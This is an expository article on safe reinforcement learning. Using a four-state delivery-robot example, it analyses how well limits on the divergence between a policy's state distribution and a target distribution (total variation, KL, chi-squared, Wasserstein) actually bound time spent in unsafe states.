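# Limiting the divergence between a policy's state distribution and a target distribution as a safety constraint in reinforcement learning

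## State distributions, divergences and the example used throughout

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a high total reward. Once the agent has settled on a way of acting, the shares of time it spends in each possible situation, or state, make up its state distribution. Several researchers have proposed using this distribution to make agents safe. The designer specifies a target distribution, typically one with little or no weight on dangerous states, and then penalises or rules out ways of acting whose state distribution is too far from the target. Judging this idea requires knowing what a state distribution includes and omits, and how its distance from the target is measured.

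### A delivery robot as a Markov decision process

The standard model of an agent and its surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for taking each action in each state, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking each action $a$ in each state $s$.

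The example used throughout is a robot that delivers parcels inside a building. It has four states: the depot D, a ledge E beside a stairwell, a detour T that avoids the stairwell, and F, the foot of the stairs after a fall. From D, the robot takes the short route to E with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the detour to T. From E, it returns to D with probability 0.9 and earns a reward of 1, or falls to F with probability 0.1 and earns nothing. From F, it returns to D on the next step with no reward. From T, it always returns to D and earns a reward of 0.6. The robot has a choice only at the depot, so $p$ describes its whole policy.

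### How often the robot visits each state

Atia, Beckus and colleagues (2020), in *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs*, work with the long-run form of the state distribution, which is the proportion of time the agent spends in each state as the number of steps goes to infinity:

$$d_\pi(s) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \Pr(s_t = s).$$

For the robot these shares follow from a little bookkeeping. Write D, E, T and F for the shares as well as the states. The robot reaches E only from D, and does so on a fraction $p$ of its visits there, so E = $p$D. In the same way T = $(1-p)$D, and F = 0.1E = $0.1p$D. The four shares sum to one, which gives D$(2 + 0.1p) = 1$ and therefore

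$$D = \frac{1}{2+0.1p},\quad E = \frac{p}{2+0.1p},\quad T = \frac{1-p}{2+0.1p},\quad F = \frac{0.1p}{2+0.1p}.$$

The denominator is the average length of a round trip, which takes two steps, or three if the robot falls. The average reward per step is the sum over states of each state's share times its expected reward, which is 0.9 at E and 0.6 at T. This gives $(0.6 + 0.3p)/(2 + 0.1p)$.

| | $p = 0$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 1$ |
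|---|---|---|---|
| Depot D | 0.500 | 0.488 | 0.476 |
| Ledge E | 0 | 0.244 | 0.476 |
| Detour T | 0.500 | 0.244 | 0 |
| Fallen F | 0 | 0.024 | 0.048 |
| Average reward per step | 0.300 | 0.366 | 0.429 |

The reward is highest at $p = 1$, so a robot that learns only from this reward will take the short route every time and spend one step in 21 at the foot of the stairs.

When $p = 0$, the robot alternates between D and T at every step, so the probability that it is at the depot alternates between one and zero and has no limit. The time average in the definition still exists and equals one half, which is why Atia and colleagues use it.

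Much of the literature uses a discounted form instead, in which early steps weigh more than late ones. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, cover both forms with one definition. They weight the state at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between zero and one, and divide by the sum of the weights. With $\gamma = 1$ this is the long-run average, and with $\gamma < 1$ it becomes

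$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s).$$

The discounted distribution is the long-run distribution of a process that, at every step, restarts from the initial state with probability $1-\gamma$. Each restart returns the robot to the depot, two steps from F, so it has less opportunity to fall. For $p = 1$, the long-run share of F is 0.048, but the discounted share is 0.041 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and only 0.016 at $\gamma = 0.5$. The policy is the same in all three cases, so a limit on time spent in F is ambiguous unless the designer specifies which distribution it applies to.

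Differences in scaling can also cause confusion. In *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Chen and Fan (2021) omit the factor $1-\gamma$, so their "density" is an expected discounted number of visits and need not sum to one. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the density at F is 0.41, compared with 0.041 in the normalised form.

The occupancy measure extends the state distribution to include actions. It is the share of time in which the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, or $\mu_\pi(s,a) = d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the discounted version and note that a policy's return, suitably normalised, is the expected reward under this measure, $\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)R(s,a)$. The difference between the state distribution and the occupancy measure hardly matters for the robot, because one can recover its policy from the states alone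 as $p$ = E/D. This isn't possible in general. Liu and colleagues describe states arranged on a circle and two policies, one that tends to move clockwise and one that tends to move counterclockwise with the same probability. These policies have identical state distributions even though they tend to move in opposite directions.

Both objects also discard the order of the agent's visits. They record how much time the agent spends at F, but not whether that time came early or late, or in one long stay or many short ones.

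### Which distributions a policy can produce

A designer can write down any four non-negative numbers that sum to one and declare them the target. The robot may have no way of producing them. Whatever probability enters a state must also leave it, and the transition probabilities fix where it can go. Liu and colleagues state this flow condition for both forms at once. With $\mu_0$ as the initial distribution, every state $s'$ has to satisfy

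$$d_\pi(s') = (1-\gamma)\,\mu_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a).$$

The first term is the probability mass that enters at the start, and the second is the mass that arrives from other states. In the long-run form, with $\gamma = 1$, the first term vanishes and inflow equals outflow. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the equation as a conservation law for probability mass.

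For the robot, the condition means that the depot's share can never exceed one half, since the robot leaves D at every step and needs at least one more to get back. More important for safety, F is always one tenth of E. Suppose the designer wants the robot to split its trips evenly and never fall, and writes the target D = 0.5, E = 0.25, T = 0.25, F = 0. No policy produces this distribution, because the building and the robot's wheels determine how often a robot on the ledge falls, regardless of the target.

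The flow equations are linear in the occupancy measure, so the set of reachable measures is a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents (*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The robot's polytope is a line segment in four-dimensional space, running from the $p = 0$ column of the table to the $p = 1$ column. *Learning Density-Based Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* (2023) states that, in the discounted case, any function on state-action pairs that satisfies the flow constraints is the occupancy measure of some policy. Dividing each pair's share by the total share of its state gives the policy's action probabilities in every state the agent visits. A designer can therefore search over occupancy measures, where the problem is often much easier, and convert the result back into a policy.

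That translation is less dependable for long-run shares. Atia and colleagues show that it can fail when a policy can trap the agent in one of several separate parts of the environment. The policy derived from a solution may then have a different long-run distribution from the solution. This problem does not arise for the robot because it always returns to the depot.

### Four measures of divergence

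A divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero when they are equal. Below, $d$ is the policy's state distribution and $q$ is the target distribution. *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) is the source of the formulas for the first three divergences and most of the facts about them.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

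$$\mathrm{TV}(d,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s |d(s) - q(s)|.$$

The total variation distance lies between zero and one. It is the share of time you would have to reassign from some states to others to turn one distribution into the other, regardless of which states are involved.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, also known as relative entropy, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,q) = \sum_s d(s)\log\frac{d(s)}{q(s)}.$$

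It is sensitive to states that are many times more probable under the policy than under the target, and is infinite if the policy ever visits a state that has probability zero under the target.

The chi-squared divergence squares the differences and divides by the target:

$$\chi^2(d\,\|\,q) = \sum_s \frac{(d(s)-q(s))^2}{q(s)}.$$

Like the KL divergence, the $\chi^2$ divergence is infinite if the policy visits states that the target excludes. It grows with the ratio $d(s)/q(s)$, whereas KL grows with the logarithm of that ratio, so a large excess on a rare state increases $\chi^2$ far more than KL.

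The Wasserstein distance starts from a different picture. Treat the two distributions as piles of sand and ask for the cheapest way to reshape one into the other, when moving a unit of sand from $s$ to $s'$ costs the distance $c(s,s')$:

$$W(d,q) = \min_{\Gamma}\sum_{s,s'}\Gamma(s,s')\,c(s,s').$$

Here $\Gamma$ ranges over the transport plans, which are tables of how much probability to move from each state to every state, with row and column totals that match $d$ and $q$. The result depends on both how much probability differs between $d$ and $q$ and how far it has to move.

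Gibbs and Su point out that total variation, KL and chi-squared are all f-divergences, which have the form $\sum_s q(s)\,f(d(s)/q(s))$ for some convex function $f$. Each term in the sum depends on only one state, so swapping the names of the ledge and the detour in both distributions leaves the value unchanged. An f-divergence therefore doesn't account for which states are near each other or which are worse. The Wasserstein distance does, but only through the designer's choice of $c$. Zhu and colleagues stress that this choice is a modelling decision that changes which distributions count as a good match.

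When the target is the robot that takes the short route half the time, the robot that always takes it has a total variation of 0.256 from the target, a KL divergence of 0.339 (with natural logarithms) and a chi-squared divergence of 0.488. If the always-short robot is the target instead, total variation is still 0.256, but KL and chi-squared both become infinite because the other robot visits T and the new target never does. Two papers that report "the KL divergence to the target" may therefore be reporting quite different quantities if they put the arguments in a different order.

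If any two distinct states are one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance is again 0.256, because with that choice of $c$ it equals total variation. If the designer instead places F five units from every other state, the distance rises to 0.348, and the extra time at the foot of the stairs accounts for a third of it, up from one eleventh. Both robots behave as before, so the greater weight on falling comes entirely from the designer's choice of $c$.

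### Penalties, constraints and two alternatives

The designer can use a divergence as a penalty or as a constraint. With a penalty, the agent maximises $J(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Div}(d_\pi, q)$, where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected reward. With a constraint, it maximises $J(\pi)$ among the policies for which $\mathrm{Div}(d_\pi, q) \le \varepsilon$. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that people treat the two as interchangeable far too readily. The limit $\varepsilon$ caps the divergence directly, while $\lambda$ only sets the rate of exchange between reward and divergence, so the designer cannot tell from $\lambda$ alone how large the divergence will be.

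In the robot example, let the target be the state distribution of the robot that always takes the detour, and measure divergence by total variation. Average reward and total variation both rise linearly along the segment of reachable distributions, with reward rising by about 0.245 per unit of total variation. The best penalised policy is therefore $p = 1$ when $\lambda$ is below 0.245, the same as with no penalty, and $p = 0$ when $\lambda$ is above it. At exactly that value, all policies tie. A designer who wanted the best policy with a total variation of at most 0.1 would find it only by luck when tuning $\lambda$, whereas imposing that limit as a constraint gives $p \approx 0.18$ directly, with an average reward of 0.325.

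In this mild case, at least one coefficient allows the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues construct a small non-convex problem in which no coefficient does. They minimise $\cos x$ subject to $\sin x \le \varepsilon$, for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ and $\varepsilon$ strictly between 0 and 1. The constrained solution lies in the interior, but every fixed penalty sends $x$ to one end or the other. Training a neural network is also a non-convex problem, so their warning applies to most modern reinforcement learning. They concede that a constrained problem can be hard to solve, and that a policy that meets the limit in training may break it on new data. A constrained problem may also have no solution. For the unreachable target from earlier, the even split without falls, no policy comes closer than a total variation of 0.024, so any tighter limit rules out every policy. A penalty would still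 return a policy, with no sign of a problem.

They accept penalties for soft preferences but not for non-negotiable requirements, and "do not fall down the stairs" is presumably non-negotiable.

Two older approaches define safety constraints without a target distribution. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the agent maximises reward while keeping the expected total of a separate cost under a budget. In the example, the cost could be 1 for each step the robot spends at F.

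A shield works on single actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a runtime module that modifies or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the environment. The robot's shield might remove the short route from the options at D.

Both of these refer directly to the fall or to the action that risks it. A target distribution does so only indirectly, by setting the share of time the robot should spend in each state. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning through Optimal Transport Theory* (Baheri, 2023) subtracts from the reward a penalty for distance to a "risk distribution" over states, and proves that the policy that minimises this distance is "safer". "Safer" here means that the policy's state distribution is closer to the risk distribution, so the theorem is true by definition and does not address falls down the stairwell. The designer of the delivery robot chooses four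 numbers, one each for D, E, T and F, and a limit on how far the robot's state distribution may diverge from them. Can any choice of those numbers express "do not fall"?

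## What closeness to the target guarantees about unsafe states

If the designer gives F a target share of zero and sets any finite limit on the KL divergence, the constraint rules out any fall, because every policy that visits F has an infinite divergence. The robot must also stay off the ledge, since each trip there risks a fall. Other targets and divergences guarantee less, and in some cases the policy closest to the target is one that falls.

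### Bounds on the time spent in unsafe states

Let $U$ be the set of unsafe states, $d(U)$ the share of time the policy spends there, and $v = q(U)$ the target's share. For the robot, $U$ contains only F. If the policy's divergence from the target is at most $\varepsilon$, the following upper bounds on $d(U)$ hold for both discounted and long-run shares.

| Divergence at most $\varepsilon$ | Upper bound on $d(U)$ | The same bound when $v = 0$ |
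|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $v + \varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| KL, policy first | $v + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ | 0 |
| Chi-squared | $v + \sqrt{\varepsilon\, v(1-v)}$ | 0 |
| Wasserstein-1 | none without a margin | $\varepsilon/m$, if the target lies at least $m$ from $U$ |

The total variation bound follows from an equivalent definition in Gibbs and Su, which says that total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of states. $U$ is one such set, so the policy's probability of being in $U$ can exceed the target's by at most $\varepsilon$. If the target avoids $U$, a limit of 0.1 therefore allows an agent to spend up to a tenth of its time there. The delivery robot stays well below this limit. If the target is the robot that always takes the detour, the riskiest policy allowed, $p \approx 0.18$, spends 0.9% of its steps at F, because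 every step at F comes with ten steps at E, which also count towards the divergence. The robot's maximum time at F is thus eleven times smaller than the general bound, but a designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities cannot rely on this.

For KL, the bound in the table comes from Pinsker's inequality, which states that total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. This limit does not depend on $v$, so the resulting bound is loose when $v$ is small. Merging all states into two groups, $U$ and the rest, gives a tighter bound. Merging cannot increase the KL divergence, so the divergence between the two merged distributions is also at most $\varepsilon$, and the tighter bound is the largest $d(U)$ that satisfies this. With $v = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Pinsker's inequality limits time in $U$ to 22.5%, while merging limits it to 3.7%, which is still 37 times the target's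 share.

The complete exclusion of $U$ at $v = 0$ depends on the order of the KL arguments. If the designer limits $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,d)$ instead, the policy may visit states that the target excludes, and the merged calculation gives $d(U) \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$, or 9.5% for a limit of 0.1. Exclusion can also make training difficult because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, a learner often visits states outside the target early in training, where a KL term may be undefined or dominated by regions with almost no probability. A designer who avoids this by giving every state a small positive probability loses the exclusion and gets only a bound like the 3.7% above.

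The chi-squared bound takes one line. The differences $d(s) - q(s)$ sum to zero, so subtracting the constant $v$ from the indicator $\mathbf{1}_U(s)$, which is 1 in $U$ and 0 elsewhere, changes nothing. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

$$d(U) - v = \sum_s \frac{d(s)-q(s)}{\sqrt{q(s)}}\cdot\sqrt{q(s)}\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}_U(s)-v\bigr) \;\le\; \sqrt{\chi^2(d\,\|\,q)}\;\sqrt{v(1-v)}.$$

With $v = 0.001$ and a chi-squared limit of 1, the policy may spend up to 3.3% of its time in $U$. The permitted excess shrinks with the square root of $v$, so a target share a hundred times smaller reduces it only tenfold. Using the chi-squared limit directly gives a much tighter bound than converting it to KL first. *An Optimal Transport View on Generalization* (2018) gives the relation $\mathrm{KL} \le \log(1+\chi^2)$, so a chi-squared limit of 1 implies a KL limit of 0.69, from which Pinsker's inequality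 gives a bound of 59%.

The Wasserstein-1 distance defined in the previous section requires a different argument. Suppose every state with a positive target share lies at least a distance $m$ from $U$. The policy's probability in $U$ must then travel at least $m$ to reach the target, so $W_1 \ge m\,d(U)$ and $d(U) \le W_1/m$. If part of the target lies closer than $m$, its share is added to the bound. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) treats the general problem of finding the largest probability that a set can have within a given transport cost of a reference distribution. The worst case moves probability to the nearest points of the set, so a target right next to $U$ offers almost no protection. This problem does not arise with total variation, which is the Wasserstein-1 distance when all states are one unit apart, so $m$ is always 1.

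### When the policy that falls is closer to the target

The robot's four states can be placed on a line that roughly follows the floor plan, with T at −1, D at 0, E at 1 and F at 1.1, just past the ledge. The designer wants the robot to use the short route without falling, and sets a target distribution with probability one half at D and one half at E.

On a line, the Wasserstein-1 distance is the area between the two cumulative distributions. For the robot that always takes the short route, the cumulative probability between D and E is 0.476 under the policy and 0.5 under the target, which adds 0.024 over a length of 1. Between E and F, the values are 0.952 and 1, which adds 0.005 over a length of 0.1. The total is about 0.029. The robot that never falls has half of its probability at T, which must be moved two units to E to match the target, so its distance is 1.0.

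The robot that spends one step in 21 at the foot of the stairs is therefore 35 times closer to the target than the robot that never falls. Any limit between 0.029 and 1.0 allows the first robot and excludes the safe one. A tighter limit doesn't help either. The target's nearest state is 0.1 from F, so a distance of 0.029 guarantees only that the robot spends less than 29% of its time at F. The closest policy takes the short route on about 95% of trips and has a distance of 0.027, so no limit that a policy can meet lowers this bound below 27%.

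The designer chooses the distances, so they could move F further away. F would have to lie 21.5 units from the ledge before the robot that never falls became the closest policy. If the robot fell on only one trip in a hundred instead of one in ten, that distance would rise to 201.5 units. The right distance depends on the fall rate, which the designer may not know in advance.

Learning the distances from data does not obviously help either. In *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024) studied how an agent can imitate an expert from a record of the states the expert visited. They tested an existing imitation method based on optimal transport on simulated locomotion tasks with two state distances, and found that the choice of distance had a large effect on performance. Their own method learns part of its distance from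 recorded runs and treats two states as close if one can be reached from the other. That is sensible for imitation, but for the robot it would put F very close to E, because the only way to reach the foot of the stairs is to fall from the ledge.

### Quotas and unreachable targets

A designer who is unsure which target to specify might choose a uniform one, with a quarter of the time in each state. The robot that always takes the detour never falls, and its total variation from this target is 0.50. If the robot takes the short route half the time, total variation drops to about 0.24, but time at the foot of the stairs rises from zero to 2.4%. A robot that always takes the short route has a total variation of 0.45, so it is also closer to the target than the one that always takes the detour.

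A positive target share for a risky state is thus an amount to match, not an upper limit. The divergence grows whether the robot spends less or more than a quarter of its time at F. KL and chi-squared behave the same way. The KL divergence from a uniform target equals the logarithm of the number of states minus the entropy of the policy's distribution, so minimising it means maximising entropy. Researchers use that objective for pure exploration, which is nearly the opposite of caution because the aim is for the agent to visit every state.

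The designer could instead put the whole target on T, the safest place in the building. No policy can stay there, because the robot returns to the depot after every visit. The closest policy takes the detour every time and has a total variation of 0.50 from the target. This is also the safe policy, so a penalty on total variation would push the robot towards it. But the guarantee is very weak. Because the target avoids F, a total variation of 0.50 shows only that the robot spends at most half its time there, when in fact it never falls. With KL or chi-squared, every policy has an infinite divergence because every policy visits D, so the penalty cannot distinguish between them.

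An unreachable target can also lead to falls that the target itself excludes. The even split without falls from the previous section gives F a share of zero, but the closest policy by total variation takes the short route on about 49% of trips and spends 2.4% of its time at F. Under KL, the same target permits only the detour, whose divergence is 0.35. Under any KL limit that a policy can meet, the robot therefore never uses the ledge, although the target has it there a quarter of the time.

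### From a share of time to the chance of a visit

Someone responsible for the stairwell probably wants to know how likely the robot is to fall during a shift. A limit on time shares answers this only indirectly. Take the discounted distribution with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a shift of 100 steps. A single step in $U$ at the end of the shift adds $0.01 \times 0.99^{99} \approx 0.0037$ to that run's discounted share, and an earlier step adds more. Averaging over runs gives, for a shift of $H$ steps,

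$$\Pr(\text{visit to } U \text{ within } H \text{ steps}) \;\le\; \frac{d(U)}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{H-1}}.$$

To guarantee a probability below 1%, the discounted share of $U$ has to stay below about 0.000037.

Few divergence limits are that tight. If the target avoids $U$, the limit on total variation would have to be 0.000037, and using Pinsker's inequality, the limit on KL would have to be about $3 \times 10^{-9}$. A chi-squared limit of 1 would suffice only if the target's share of $U$ were about one part in a billion. Such small shares are also hard to check, since an agent that meets the limit exactly would be in $U$ about once in every 27,000 states sampled from its discounted distribution.

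The bound is conservative because it covers the worst possible timing. A discounted share of 0.001 could come from an agent that starts in $U$ and stays there forever in one run out of a thousand, or from one that makes a single brief visit at the end of the shift in 27% of runs. The delivery robot's risk can be calculated exactly. It has 49 chances to fall in 100 steps, and the probability of a fall stays below 1% if it takes the short route on no more than about one trip in 490. Its discounted share of F is then 0.0001, about 2.7 times what the general bound allows. A robot that always takes the short route spends less than 5% of its time at F but has a 99.4% chance of falling within the shift.

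### What an average over runs hides

The state distribution doesn't record the order of visits, so no target over the robot's four states can express a rule such as "return to the depot for a brake check before the next trip to the ledge".

The state distribution also averages over runs. A robot that takes the short route on one trip in 50 spends 0.1% of its time at F. In about 91% of 100-step shifts it doesn't fall at all, and in the others it spends at least 1% of its steps at F, ten times the average.

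Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, examine what follows from this for convex reinforcement learning, the branch of the field in which the objective is a convex function of the state distribution. Divergence penalties belong to it. The usual objective takes the average distribution over infinitely many runs and computes its divergence from the target. An operator who runs the agent once sees the divergence of that single run. Write $\hat d$ for the state distribution of a single run, so that $d_\pi$ is its expected value. Jensen's inequality for convex functions then gives

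$$\mathrm{Div}(d_\pi, q) = \mathrm{Div}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\hat d\,], q\bigr) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Div}(\hat d, q)\bigr].$$

The average distribution can therefore be close to the target even when single runs diverge from it by a large amount on average. For chi-squared, the gap between the two divergences is exactly $\sum_s \mathrm{Var}(\hat d(s))/q(s)$. Suppose the target gives $U$ a share of 0.001, and the agent spends one run in a thousand entirely in $U$ and the rest entirely outside it. If the safe states count as a single state, the average distribution matches the target perfectly, so its divergence is zero. The divergence of a single run is 1 on average, and almost all of that comes from the runs spent in $U$, which each have a divergence of 999.

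According to Mutti and colleagues, this problem affects KL divergence from an expert's distribution, entropy and several measures of risk. It doesn't affect expected reward, even under a linear constraint such as a cap on the expected time in $U$. The bounds in the table therefore still hold for the expected time in $U$, however few runs there are, but they don't limit the time in $U$ during any particular run.

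How large is the gap in practice? Mutti and colleagues bound the loss from optimising the infinite-run objective when the agent gets only $n$ runs. With probability at least $1-\delta$ it is at most

$$4LT\sqrt{\frac{2S\log(4T/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $T$ is the length of a run, $S$ the number of states and $L$ the maximum rate at which the objective changes with the distribution. For total variation $L$ is one half. With the robot's four states, runs of 100 steps, $\delta = 0.05$ and a single run, the bound is about 1,700, although total variation can never exceed 1. It becomes informative only after nearly three million runs. The authors acknowledge that the bound covers all problems at once and need not indicate a large gap in any one of them.

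Their small experiments are better evidence. In one, an agent has 12 steps to match an expert who spends a third of the time in one state and two thirds in another, and KL measures the mismatch. The best policy for a single run uses the history of visited states and matches the expert exactly, while the best policy for infinitely many runs uses only the current state, and some of its runs miss the target.

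They suggested that the problem fades when runs are infinitely long, but *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) shows that this is only partly true. In its counterexample, the agent moves from an initial state to one of two other states and stays there forever. If the agent chooses at random and the target is half the time in each, the average long-run distribution matches the target exactly, but every run has a total variation of 0.5 from it. With discounted shares, a gap generally remains however long the runs are, and for strongly convex objectives it shrinks no faster than in proportion to one over the number of runs. With long-run shares, the gap disappears if every policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states and the objective is continuous and bounded. The delivery robot meets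 the condition on states because it always returns to the depot, so its shares match the average in a long enough run, but a shift of 100 steps is too short for this.

### Adding history to the state

An agent can respond to what has already happened in a run only if its policy has access to that history. Mutti and colleagues provide this access by redefining the state as the entire sequence of states and actions so far. The agent receives a reward only at the end of the run, equal to the value of the objective for that run's own distribution. The problem is then an ordinary MDP, which standard methods can solve in principle, but the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the run.

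In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) replace the full history with a running tally of discounted visits to each state-action pair. They prove that, in the discounted setting, the current state and the tally are enough to choose actions optimally. The number of possible tallies is still enormous, and they prove that deciding whether any policy achieves a given value is NP-hard, even for a smooth convex objective. They therefore plan only for the run in progress, using a tree search that simulates possible futures from the current state and tally.

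Tests on small problems compared this planner with the best policy for infinitely many runs. One task was to match a given policy's occupancy measure, with error measured as squared distance. The planner reduced the average error of a single run from 0.05 to 0.02 in a grid world with slippery ice, and from 0.07 to 0.04 in a simulation of a car climbing a hill. In a taxi simulation, both had an error of 0.05. Each setting had only ten runs, and the planner needs a simulator of the environment. These experiments minimise the error but don't impose a safety limit on it. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) notes that far fewer works study convex reinforcement learning with safety or imitation constraints than without them.

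When the designer knows which event matters, the state needs much less memory. Suppose the robot's state includes a flag that switches on at the first fall and stays on, which doubles the number of states from four to eight. The target gives every flagged state a share of zero. A fall within the first 100 steps adds at least 0.37 to the discounted share of flagged states, because the flag counts every later step too. Keeping that share below 0.0037 therefore keeps the probability of such a fall under 1%. This limit is a hundred times looser than the 0.000037 required without the flag. The long-run form doesn't help here, because any robot that ever takes the short route eventually falls. Its long-run share of flagged states is 1 whether it takes that route on every trip or on one trip in a million.

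## Policy optimisation with prescribed state distributions

A reinforcement learning algorithm learns from rewards for single steps, but a divergence is one number for the whole state distribution. To train a policy with a divergence penalty, a designer therefore has to convert that number into a separate penalty for each state.

### From a divergence to a charge for each state

Let $\theta$ be any parameter of the policy, such as the robot's $p$, and let $r(s)$ be the expected reward in state $s$. The average reward is $\sum_s d_\theta(s)\,r(s)$, so by the chain rule the penalised objective changes with $\theta$ at the rate

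$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\Bigl[J(\pi_\theta)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Div}(d_\theta,q)\Bigr]=\sum_s \frac{\partial d_\theta(s)}{\partial\theta}\,\bigl[r(s)-\lambda\,g(s)\bigr],\qquad g(s)=\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Div}(d,q)}{\partial d(s)}\bigg|_{d=d_\theta}.$$

The penalised objective has the same gradient as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward $r(s)-\lambda g(s)$. Policy gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps that raise its reward, can therefore handle the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) derives this result for general functions of the occupancy measure, with a separate penalty for each state-action pair.

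Suppose the robot has $p = 0.5$, so its shares of D, E, T and F are 0.488, 0.244, 0.244 and 0.024. The designer wants it to take the detour almost always and sets the target shares to 0.49, 0.01, 0.49 and 0.01. The charges $g(s)$ are then as follows.

| Divergence | $g(s)$ | D | E | T | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, policy first | $\log(d(s)/q(s))$ | 0.00 | 3.19 | −0.70 | 0.89 |
| Chi-squared | $2(d(s)/q(s)-1)$ | −0.01 | 46.8 | −1.00 | 2.88 |
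| Total variation | $\tfrac12$ if $d(s)>q(s)$, $-\tfrac12$ if $d(s)<q(s)$ | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wasserstein, floor plan | $\varphi(s)$ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1.1 |
| Wasserstein, F five units away | $\varphi(s)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to $d(s)$ is $\log(d(s)/q(s))+1$. The table omits the 1 because the probabilities $d(s)$ always sum to one, so adding the same constant to every state's penalty doesn't change the gradient.

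Under KL, the ledge has a charge of 3.19 and the foot of the stairs only 0.89, even though being on the ledge is harmful only if the robot falls. The ledge has the higher charge because the robot is there 24 times as often as the target specifies, compared with 2.4 times as often at the foot of the stairs. When $p$ rises slightly, the ledge accounts for 80% of the increase in KL, the reduced time on the detour for 18%, and the falls for 2%.

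For the Wasserstein distance, the penalty on each state is given by the Kantorovich potential $\varphi$, the function that maximises $\sum_s \varphi(s)\,(d(s)-q(s))$ subject to $\varphi(s)-\varphi(s') \le c(s,s')$ for every pair of states. The maximum equals the Wasserstein distance, and $\varphi(s)$ measures how much the transport cost rises when a little more probability is placed on $s$. On the floor plan from the previous section, F is just past the ledge, so the penalty for a fall is barely larger than the penalty for standing on the ledge. If F is instead five units from every other state, and the others are one unit apart, the penalty for a fall is five times as large as the penalty for standing on the ledge.

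When there are many states, the potential has to be learned. In *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning*, Durugkar, Niekum and colleagues (2021) train a function to be high at a goal and low in the states the agent visits, while limiting its expected change over each transition. The agent then uses this function as a reward. They measure distance to the goal as the expected number of steps, which suits reaching goals quickly but not avoiding falls. If the goal is the depot, the penalty is lower at the foot of the stairs (1) than on the ledge (1.1), because a fallen robot is certain to return to the depot on the next step.

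### Why the charges must keep changing

At $p = 0.5$, the KL penalty pushes the robot towards the detour once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.067. This is the safe direction, since the robot can fall only from the ledge, but the push stops being safe before the robot matches the target. In *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) suggest that a roboticist might give dangerous states a small target share, as the designer does here with 1% at F. At $p = 0.02$, the ledge has almost exactly its target share, but F has only a tenth of its share, so its charge is −2.3. The robot therefore earns a bonus of $2.3\lambda$ for every step at the foot of the stairs. KL is smallest at $p \approx 0.025$, where the robot uses the ledge more than the target specifies because the extra falls bring F closer to its target share.

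If a designer calculates the charges once, at $p = 0.5$, and trains the robot on them until it stops improving, the robot ends at $p = 0$ when $\lambda$ is above 0.067. The ledge's share is then zero, so recalculated charges would include an unlimited bonus for going there, and a second round of training would give $p = 1$. The detour's share would then be zero, and a third round would return the robot to $p = 0$. With further rounds, the robot would keep alternating between the two extremes and never settle near the target.

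A fixed reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, but matching a distribution often requires a stochastic one. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026) note in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that in general no fixed reward can replace an objective that is nonlinear in the occupancy measure.

Lee and colleagues stop the alternation by averaging over past policies. They fit a model of the state distribution to the states that all earlier policies visited, and train the next policy with penalties computed from that model. The final policy is a mixture that picks one of the earlier policies at random at the start of each run. For the robot, a mixture that uses $p = 1$ in 2.1% of shifts and $p = 0$ in the rest spends the target 1% of its time on the ledge on average. About 2% of 100-step shifts then include a fall, and usually several.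 The robot from the previous section, which takes the short route on one trip in 50, falls in about 9% of shifts, although both spend almost the same time at F.

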